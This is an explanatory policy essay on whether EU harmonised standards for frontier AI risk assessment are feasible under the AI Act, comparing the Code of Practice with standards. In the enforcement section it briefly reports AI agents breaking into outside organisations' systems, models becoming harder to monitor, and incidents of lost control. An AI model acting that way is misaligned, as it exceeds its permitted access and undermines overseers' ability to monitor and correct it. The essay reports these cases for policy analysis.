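# Is frontier AI risk assessment mature enough for harmonised standards?

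## Harmonised standards, codes of practice and what the AI Act asks of frontier models

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly covers AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT that can do many different tasks. Companies that develop the most capable of these, often called frontier models, must test them for severe risks and reduce the risks they find. The law sets out these duties in only a few lines. In much of EU product law, expert committees write technical standards that explain how to meet such duties, and a company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Nobody has written such standards for frontier models. Whether experts could write good ones yet depends on whether the methods for finding, measuring and reducing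 these risks are settled enough for them to agree on a text and for a regulator to rely on it.

The matter became more pressing in 2026. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for a year, but, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explained, the European Commission could not investigate or punish a breach until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists what the Commission can do since that date. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model in order to test it, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers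 from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their risk duties. (Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so he saw the requests from the receiving end.)

The Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for frontier models as of 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated *AI Act* (2025), its timeline of the law's implementation. The Commission instead points companies to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to try out the Code before starting on standards, and that companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

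### Which models, and which duties

The Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Article 51 does not specify a test for these capabilities. It refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do and a poorer guide to what harm it might cause.

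Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law as amended in July 2026, shows how the threshold works. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology changes.

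Article 3(65), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on the model and sell to others. The Act separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Showing that a model can do something dangerous is therefore only part of assessing its risk, since the finding gives neither the probability nor the severity.

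Article 55 places four duties on the developers of these models:

- They must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
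- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies.
- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These add to the duties that Article 53 sets for all general-purpose models, which cover technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Developers who publish their models under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Article 53 duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

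Article 55 requires "standardised protocols" but names none, so someone has to produce agreed test methods. It also requires companies to "mitigate" risk and keep security "adequate", but the Act gives no figure or comparison to show how much risk may remain.

### How a standard acquires legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body adopts at the Commission's request in support of an EU law. The bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which cover general, electrotechnical and telecommunications standards. The request starts everything. In it the Commission sets out which legal requirements the standard should cover, after consulting the member states' representatives on the AI Board and other interested parties. Its request of May 2023 on AI covers only high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, and leaves out the duties on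 general-purpose models, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* points out. (The centre is the Commission's in-house scientific service.)

The next step is drafting, which for the AI Act is done by JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. They work by consensus, which requires the absence of sustained opposition on important points but not unanimity. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and do not draft. Agreement can be slow even on preliminaries. The Joint Research Centre found that experts struggled to agree on which new documents to start and what each should cover.

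When a draft is ready, the national bodies comment on it in a stage called the enquiry and later vote on it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describes this process and reports that the Commission, which sometimes hires outside consultants to judge whether a draft suits the law it supports, decided to assess the AI Act drafts itself. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the draft as a European standard, but publication alone gives it no special effect under the Act. The first standard for the Act, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the request and well past its deadline.

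The Commission then checks the published text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Article 40 then gives whoever follows it a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation, this means the public authority must show that the company has not complied.

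If the Commission suspects that a developer tested a model too lightly before release and no standard is in place, the developer has to explain why its tests satisfy Article 55, and the Commission decides whether the explanation is good enough. If a cited standard covered model testing and the developer had followed it, the law would treat the duty as met unless the Commission proved otherwise. In a settled field, this difference is mostly one of convenience. But where experts still disagree about what a test result means, whoever carries the burden of proof tends to lose the unclear cases, so a standard would shift the disadvantage of scientific uncertainty from the developer to the regulator.

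A developer need not use a standard, and if it does, the Commission can still rebut the presumption with evidence. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on incident reporting would create no presumption about model testing. The Joint Research Centre notes that a text containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give the presumption, and that standard-writers should describe methods precisely enough for someone to verify that a company has applied them. The centre was writing about high-risk systems, but its reasoning also applies to models, since an authority cannot presume compliance with a clause that nobody can check.

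The AI Act leaves unclear whether the Commission must request standards for frontier models. Article 40(2), given in its current form in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to issue requests "without undue delay" covering all the requirements for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", requests covering the obligations on general-purpose models. "As applicable" could mean that the Commission must request standards for models too, or that it may decide when they are needed. The Commission has so far acted on the second reading. Legislators did not change this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke thought it unclear whether the amendment replaced the whole paragraph, but the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shows that it only adds a passage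 about companies subject to both the AI Act and other product laws.

### The Code in the meantime

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, keeps that wording. A developer who uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses case by case.

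Following the Code brings a developer less legal benefit than following a cited standard. In recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, legislators stated that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result. Signing still benefits a developer, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

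It is unclear exactly when a standard would replace the Code. "Published" could refer to the day CEN and CENELEC release the standard or the later day when it is cited in the Official Journal, and only the citation creates the presumption of conformity. It is also unclear what would happen to the Code if the first standard covered only cybersecurity. The sensible reading is that developers could keep using the Code for their other duties, but nobody has had to settle the question.

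The European Commission can also issue guidelines and common specifications. Guidelines set out how it interprets the law. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for general-purpose models, they are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Common specifications, which the Commission writes itself under Article 41, are a substitute for standards.

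| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal effect | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity after citation in the Official Journal | New draft, enquiry and vote, then a new assessment and citation |
| The Code | Independent experts appointed by the Commission, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society | A means of demonstrating compliance; no presumption | The AI Office organises a review; the Commission assesses the new text |
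| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Not binding; a guide to its enforcement | The Commission issues a new version |
| Common specifications | The Commission, subject to a vote by member states' representatives | Presumption of conformity | A further Commission act; repeal once a cited standard covers the same duties |
| International standard (such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation) | Committees of the global bodies ISO and IEC | None by itself; European bodies can adopt it in answer to a request | Revision by ISO and IEC |

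The instruments that the Commission can change quickly carry the least legal weight. Common specifications carry more, but the Commission may adopt them only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable. It has made no such request for frontier models, so it cannot adopt common specifications for them. International standards are not an easy substitute either. The Commission judged that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act and asked for a new European standard on quality management. The Joint Research Centre finds a more general mismatch, because existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

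### What "mature enough" means

Risk managers commonly divide their work into stages, and five of them help show where the Article 55 duties fit. For example, a developer may worry that its model could help criminals shut down a water utility. In planning, it decides who is responsible, what it will test and how much risk it would accept. In identification, it works out how the harm could happen, for instance through an unskilled attacker who has the model write the intrusion software. In analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe each of these scenarios is, partly by testing the model on hacking tasks. In evaluation, it compares the estimates with the limit it set in planning. In mitigation, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring accounts or refusing certain requests, and then repeats the analysis to see how much risk is left. The "model evaluation" in Article 55 means testing the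 model, so it belongs to the analysis stage, not the evaluation stage.

A standard could address any of these stages, and how firm it can be depends on four tests of maturity.

Experts must agree on definitions. If one developer calls a model dangerous when it helps a novice, and another only when it helps a trained specialist, a clause requiring both to assess the danger will impose different duties on them.

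Measurements should be repeatable, so that two competent teams testing the same model by the same method get roughly the same result. For AI models, the result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, so a standard that did not specify how much elicitation is required would reward testers for doing less.

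An engineer can use the strength of a steel sample to calculate the load at which a beam will fail. To use a model's score on hacking tasks in a similar way, a standard-writer needs to know what the score implies about harm from real attacks, because the AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

Somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, because measurement alone cannot settle it. The AI Act leaves that level open for frontier models. If a standard fixed it, a committee of technical experts would be making a choice about public safety that legislators did not make.

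The four duties in Article 55 depend on these tests to different degrees. Incident reporting needs clear definitions and very little measurement, and the Act already defines a serious incident, though for AI systems, not models. Cybersecurity standards can draw on older work, since the Joint Research Centre expects some controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information-security standards to carry over to high-risk AI systems. Model evaluation and risk mitigation are harder, and the difficulty also depends on how much the standard tries to specify. Experts could require every developer to choose a limit before testing and publish the reasons for it without agreeing on what the limit should be. To write the limit itself into the standard, they would have to pass all four tests.

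## The case for relying on a code of practice for now

Three good arguments support the Commission's decision to try out the Code before it requests standards for frontier models.

The first argument is that practice has to settle before anyone can standardise it. A standard normally records what competent people in a field already do, and very few organisations manage the risks of frontier models. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, note that the Code's drafters expected its safety rules to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time. Under the Code, these companies have to describe their methods and results to the AI Office. Soder and Prović think this could produce the first empirical record of how AI companies manage risk and show which risk assessments are predictive. Suppose a company's tests suggest its model would be little help to hackers,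 and eight months later the company has to report that criminals used it in a serious breach. The AI Office would have both documents and could see that the tests had missed something. A committee that began drafting in 2025 would have had no such cases to learn from.

The second argument is that a code can be written faster than a standard. Independent experts wrote the Code in eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, while the first harmonised standard for the AI Act took more than three years. The AI Office enforces the duties and organises any revision of the Code, so its staff can use what they learn from companies' reports in the next revision.

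The third argument is that a weak standard could be worse than none, because of the presumption of conformity. Suppose a standard told developers to measure biological risk with a fixed set of exam questions, and researchers then found that a model could do badly on the questions and still be useful to someone working in a laboratory. A developer that had followed the standard would keep its presumption until the Commission proved a breach or dealt with the standard itself. The Code gives no such protection. Its Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission can therefore ask for better tests as soon as it has reason to doubt the old ones.

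The Commission could refuse to cite a bad standard, which weakens this last argument. But its officials would have to recognise the standard's flaws before citing it, and in a young field they may learn of them only later.

### What a signatory agrees to do

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A company first writes a safety framework, which sets out when the company will test a model during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as the risk grows, and who is responsible. The framework also contains a forecast of when the company's models will become more dangerous than any it has built. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

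The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could make such attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
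- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

In the analysis stage, the company tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, sets demanding requirements for the tests. Results must be reproducible and must hold outside the test environment, and testers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the criminals in the relevant scenario could. The chapter requires much less of the estimate, which can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".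 Two companies could therefore follow the chapter faithfully and give the AI Office estimates that nobody can compare.

Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using limits it sets itself. For the four compulsory risks it must define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of dangerous ability, much like the capability thresholds in companies' existing policies. At least one tier must be above what the model can do now. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its testers have underestimated the model or attackers get around its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

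CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that fixing the limits in advance stops companies from loosening them just before a launch. This is only partly true, because a company may still revise its framework as long as it records what it changed and why.

The chapter leaves the choice of safeguards fairly open. Companies can filter training data, train a model to refuse requests, monitor its use or limit access to vetted customers, but whatever they choose must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. The rules on preventing model theft are much more specific. Companies must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must encrypt stored model parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) with at least 256-bit security, and check every six months who has access to them. A company may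 replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The company must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. It includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

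Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One covers models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The other covers companies that have searched properly and found nobody qualified, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception implies that there may be too few qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop the AI Office has since held on how qualified and independent evaluators should be.

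The remaining commitments mostly concern organisation and paperwork. Companies must divide responsibility for risk among named levels of management, and the drafters recommend that the executive who monitors risk not also run research or product development. Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two days if a model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

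### How the text handles unsettled science

The Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" tests, risk models and elicitation techniques, and mostly avoids naming specific methods. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that developers of these models currently accept as the best. When researchers invent a better test, companies' duties rise without anyone editing the Code. But a developer cannot look up what the state of the art is, so it and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether a year-old elicitation technique still qualifies.

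A company can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out a risk. The drafters also wanted the AI Office to recognise new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A company that relies on an unusual method must record its reasons, so the AI Office can learn about the method and judge it.

The clause on similarly safe models spares companies from repeating work. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe, it may be able to treat the smaller ones as similarly safe, provided they have similar safeguards. The smaller models must score no more than negligibly higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must know of no other reason to think them riskier.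 They are then exempt from external evaluation and some of the reporting.

The clause is a sensible way to save effort, but it relies on benchmark scores to decide which models get less scrutiny, and it is still unsettled how well those scores indicate danger. The comparison model also need not have gone through the Code's full assessment if the company released it before July 2025 and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

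The difference between the exact security rules and the open-ended testing rules fits the argument for waiting. Computer security specialists have decades of experience with encryption and access control, so the drafters could write down numbers. For testing dangerous abilities, they had to refer to whatever the best researchers are doing. A committee writing a standard today could likewise write firm clauses on security much sooner than on testing.

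The chapter has no review clause, and the AI Act gives no date for a review. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between. On that schedule, the first review would fall around July 2027. A code may be quicker to change than a standard, but without a fixed schedule the AI Office might not update it any sooner.

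### The Code in use

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter does not apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in other ways. Meta refused to sign. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

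The signatories have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It has discussed harmful manipulation and, in March 2026, companies' forecasts of when their models will reach the next risk tier. A company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Comparing these forecasts with what happens would provide the kind of evidence the Commission says it is waiting for, though that evidence will take a few years to accumulate.

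Some parts of the Code have turned out to need explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted entirely to Commitment 8, the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It analyses the wording using the usual methods of EU law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which assigns the responsibilities, because that measure most needs clarification.

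Supporters of waiting can point out that the Commission published this advice without reopening the Code. But the report also weakens their case a little, because dividing responsibility for risk is an old problem in other industries. A committee could probably have started from those industries' practice without waiting for frontier developers to settle anything.

Enforcement began in August with a small staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Staffing matters to the argument for waiting because the AI Office can learn only from the model reports its staff have time to read.

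The Commission's first important case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), says the office did so after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

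The Commission then asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security, according to a Commission spokesperson's account in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of 6 December, it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

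So far the case supports the third argument. The companies volunteered documents, the AI Office found them inadequate, and it could demand more without first overcoming a presumption that the companies had complied. A standard might have made this harder, at least on the subjects it covered. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. A standard would not help resolve that dispute, since no technical committee can extend the scope of the law.

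The incidents reflect less well on the Code's reporting rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. OpenAI has signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Benifei's complaint does not establish that OpenAI missed the deadline, but it suggests that the AI Office was not getting news early.

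### What waiting costs

Relying on the Code has one direct disadvantage for companies, since a signatory can follow every commitment and still have no presumption of conformity. Even specialists have got this wrong, as CSET did in 2025 when it wrote that the Code offered one. If Bertuzzi of MLex is right that certainty may not come before 2030, developers could spend years guessing how the Commission interprets "state of the art".

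A defender of the Commission's policy would reply that somebody has to bear the uncertainty, and that it should be the handful of rich companies that understand their own models better than anyone else.

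## The case for starting harmonised standards now

The AI Office shares this uncertainty with the companies. Each developer chooses its own way of showing that a model is safe enough, and the AI Office has to judge each argument from scratch. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the same problem for AI products in general. Without standards, every company has to devise its own proof, and whoever checks the proofs cannot easily compare them. With a standard, the developer would know which steps to take, and the AI Office could check which clauses the developer had skipped, rather than argue about what "state of the art" meant on the day of release.

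The case for starting now does not require the science to be settled, because a standard takes years to write. If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in early 2027 and the work took as long as it did for the first AI Act standard, the text would arrive around 2030, so the case depends on how good the methods will be by then. If the Commission instead waits until experts agree, the standard will take another three years after that. Starting now would still leave the Commission free to reject the standard, since it must assess the finished text before citing it.

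Waiting may also mean that others write the first text. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials and researchers in June to help write a risk management framework for the most advanced models. European committees prefer to build on existing international standards where these fit EU law. If the American text becomes the basis for an international standard, Europeans who join late will have to correct a document designed for other purposes.

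### What companies leave out of their safety frameworks

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford led a study of how much of a standard already exists. The study, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. These include ISO 31000, which covers risk in any organisation, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

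The widest gap is in how AI companies define their risk limits. Aircraft designers must keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, and anyone can compare two aircraft against that number. AI companies mostly describe their capability thresholds in words, and they rarely explain how likely or how severe a harm each threshold represents. Anthropic, for example, has thresholds called CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and AI R&D-4 (for automating AI research), but an outsider cannot tell whether the 4 represents the same amount of risk in both. Comparing companies is even harder because some set one threshold for each kind of risk and others set several. If two developers each report that their model is below the threshold, the AI Office learns little about which model is more dangerous.

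Companies also differ on what counts as a risk. OpenAI looks at marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with a baseline. OpenAI and Meta both consider only harms that are new and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up slowly, such as the manipulation of public opinion, could fall outside that definition, even though the Code requires companies to assess manipulation.

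The comparison also found useful things in the frameworks that the older standards lack:

| Stage | Found in some safety frameworks, rare in risk standards | Found in risk standards, missing or vague in most safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Incident reporting; testing by outsiders | Reasons for each limit; adequate staff and money |
| Identification | A list of severe risks specific to frontier models | A systematic search for risks that nobody has listed yet; an account of what the company does not know |
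| Analysis | Warning signs that trigger deeper tests; tests of the model with added tools | Several methods that complement each other; estimates of likelihood and severity |
| Evaluation | Fixed outcomes, such as "do not release" | A written record of how the company compared the results with its limits |
| Mitigation | Filters against misuse; release in stages | Reasons for choosing each safeguard; a plan for putting it in place |

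Some of the older rules could go into a frontier standard almost unchanged. Under ISO 14971, a company must systematically assess what hazards the differences between two similar medical devices could create before it reuses the risk analysis of one for the other. AI companies also rely on comparisons with earlier models, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies check the differences in this way. Such a rule would improve the Code's clause on "similarly safe" models.

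This is good evidence that a committee would have plenty to work with, but Ziosi and colleagues compared published documents, and companies may do more internally. The standards also disagree on the definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971 combines the probability and severity of harm. A European committee could settle this quickly, because the AI Act uses the second definition. The standards are also abstract and were not written with frontier models in mind. Researchers have hardly explored whether established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, can reveal new risks from AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which builds on the Oxford comparison, still found few applications of established risk management to frontier AI.

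The Code closes part of the gap. It requires estimates of probability and severity, and it divides responsibility for risk into four roles that, according to the European Commission, reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It does much less to make risk assessments comparable between companies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the second draft asked companies to define their risk tiers, where possible, on a scale comparable between companies. In the final version, each company defines its own. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined.

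### What a product standard contains

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains how companies in older industries use standards to assess risk. A manufacturer typically rates each hazard for severity and likelihood, then looks up the combination in a grid that shows whether the risk is tolerable or needs reducing. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics and software, goes further. It assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to how dangerous a failure would be, and a table sets out what developers must do at each level.

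For medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19, the Commission has specified how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to measure and what result counts as a pass. Pouget and Zuhdi cite this as an example of the level of detail the Commission wants. CEN and CENELEC call requirements this precise "objectively verifiable".

AI standards had nothing comparable in 2024. The Joint Research Centre had assessed eight promising ones and rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor. One of the better examples, an engineering standard on transparency, defined five measurable levels but did not say which level a given risk called for. General-purpose models were the hardest case, because a risk assessment normally starts from a product's intended use, such as monitoring a patient's heart, and a model that writes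 poems, software and chemistry homework has no single intended use.

Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the gap filled, and suggested that standards bodies publish technical reports while they worked on full standards. However, their analysis also gives the Commission a reason to wait. Product standards are useful largely because they contain numerical values, and Pouget and Zuhdi found that AI specialists did not yet have those values. The Code has since supplied a list of four specific risks with scenarios for each, which was missing in 2024. A committee could therefore start by asking whether a model helps someone build a weapon, instead of considering every possible use.

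### The proposed taskforce on evaluation standards

The idea of starting early is older than the Code. In 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed that the EU set up a group of independent experts to write standards for testing general-purpose models and keep them up to date. Most of them worked at RAND, an American research organisation. They wanted tests to have four properties:

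- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the model under the test conditions. Changing the wording of benchmark questions can change a model's score substantially, and one researcher got noisy results from ten runs of the same test.
- **External validity:** the result also holds outside the test. Meta measured how often its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but people who download the model can cheaply remove its safeguards through further training.
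- **Reproducibility:** repeating the test with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results.
- **Portability:** other organisations can easily run the test on their own computers.

The taskforce would have approved outside evaluators, audited the tests that companies and the AI Office ran, and published new standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months. Developers would have promised it extensive access, including to versions of their models without safeguards. Paskov and colleagues wanted to place it within one of the Act's advisory bodies, not within CEN and CENELEC. They therefore supported an early start on standards, but not necessarily on harmonised ones.

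The EU now has some of the parts for the taskforce but does not seem to have set it up. One of the two proposed hosts, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, has existed since 1 June 2026. Its 60 members help develop methods for evaluating models and can formally alert the AI Office to systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). The AI Office has held its workshop on outside evaluators, and the European Commission (2025) has released six external studies on classifying and assessing general-purpose models. But the panel gives advice, and developers cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following it. Its members also have urgent matters to deal with. In October the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on incidents in which people had lost control of models.

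### Legal certainty when the standard may be wrong

A bad standard would still benefit developers by giving them legal certainty, but it would not benefit the public. Several companies now test for biological risk in different ways, so one may notice a danger that the others miss. If a standard prescribed a single flawed method, they could all miss it. Paskov and colleagues warned that evaluation standards could create a false sense of security, especially because it would be hard to tell whether the standards worked. That was still hard two years later, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence of how well AI risk management practices work in the real world.

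Bisconti and Galisai accept that AI evaluation is immature, but they propose standards that account for the uncertainty. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a standard should not demand identical outputs. It could require testers to vary the conditions in specified ways, show that the measured property stays stable, and report how much results differ between runs and between machines. Where nobody knows the safe limit, the standard could require the company to release the model in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

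Clauses like these are much less likely to be badly wrong than a fixed pass mark, though they give developers less certainty. A company that followed them would know that it had tested and reported properly, but not whether the AI Office would accept the remaining risk. This is the main weakness in the argument from legal certainty, because the clauses that would reassure companies most would also do the most damage if they were mistaken.

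The argument is also weaker for frontier models than for AI products generally. Pouget and Zuhdi worried about repeating the experience of the EU's data protection law, whose lack of clarity hurt small and medium-sized firms most. The duties in Article 55 apply to only a few companies, most of which can afford lawyers. Certainty about these duties is probably worth more to the AI Office, which has a small staff, than to the companies.

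### Whether drafting produces agreement

Supporters of an early start expect drafting to help experts converge. Two companies may both say they test models thoroughly but disagree on how many hours of elicitation that requires. When a committee asks them to agree on a number, the disagreement becomes visible and researchers know what to investigate.

Something similar happened in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues conclude that the field should start writing shared guidelines, although further research resolved this contradiction rather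 than a committee. They also want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and say nobody should rely on an auditing system before testing it in practice. A harmonised standard gains legal force as soon as the Commission cites it, which leaves little time for such testing.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a more modest plan in which standards bodies would list the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, so that every company tests for the same ones. He admits that the list would need frequent updates and that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, so he would begin with the parts they agree on. Companies could settle a first version through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and a standards body could then bring in other experts to improve it. He notes that this has worked before, when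 an industry consortium's method for rating the energy efficiency of servers became the basis of an international standard.

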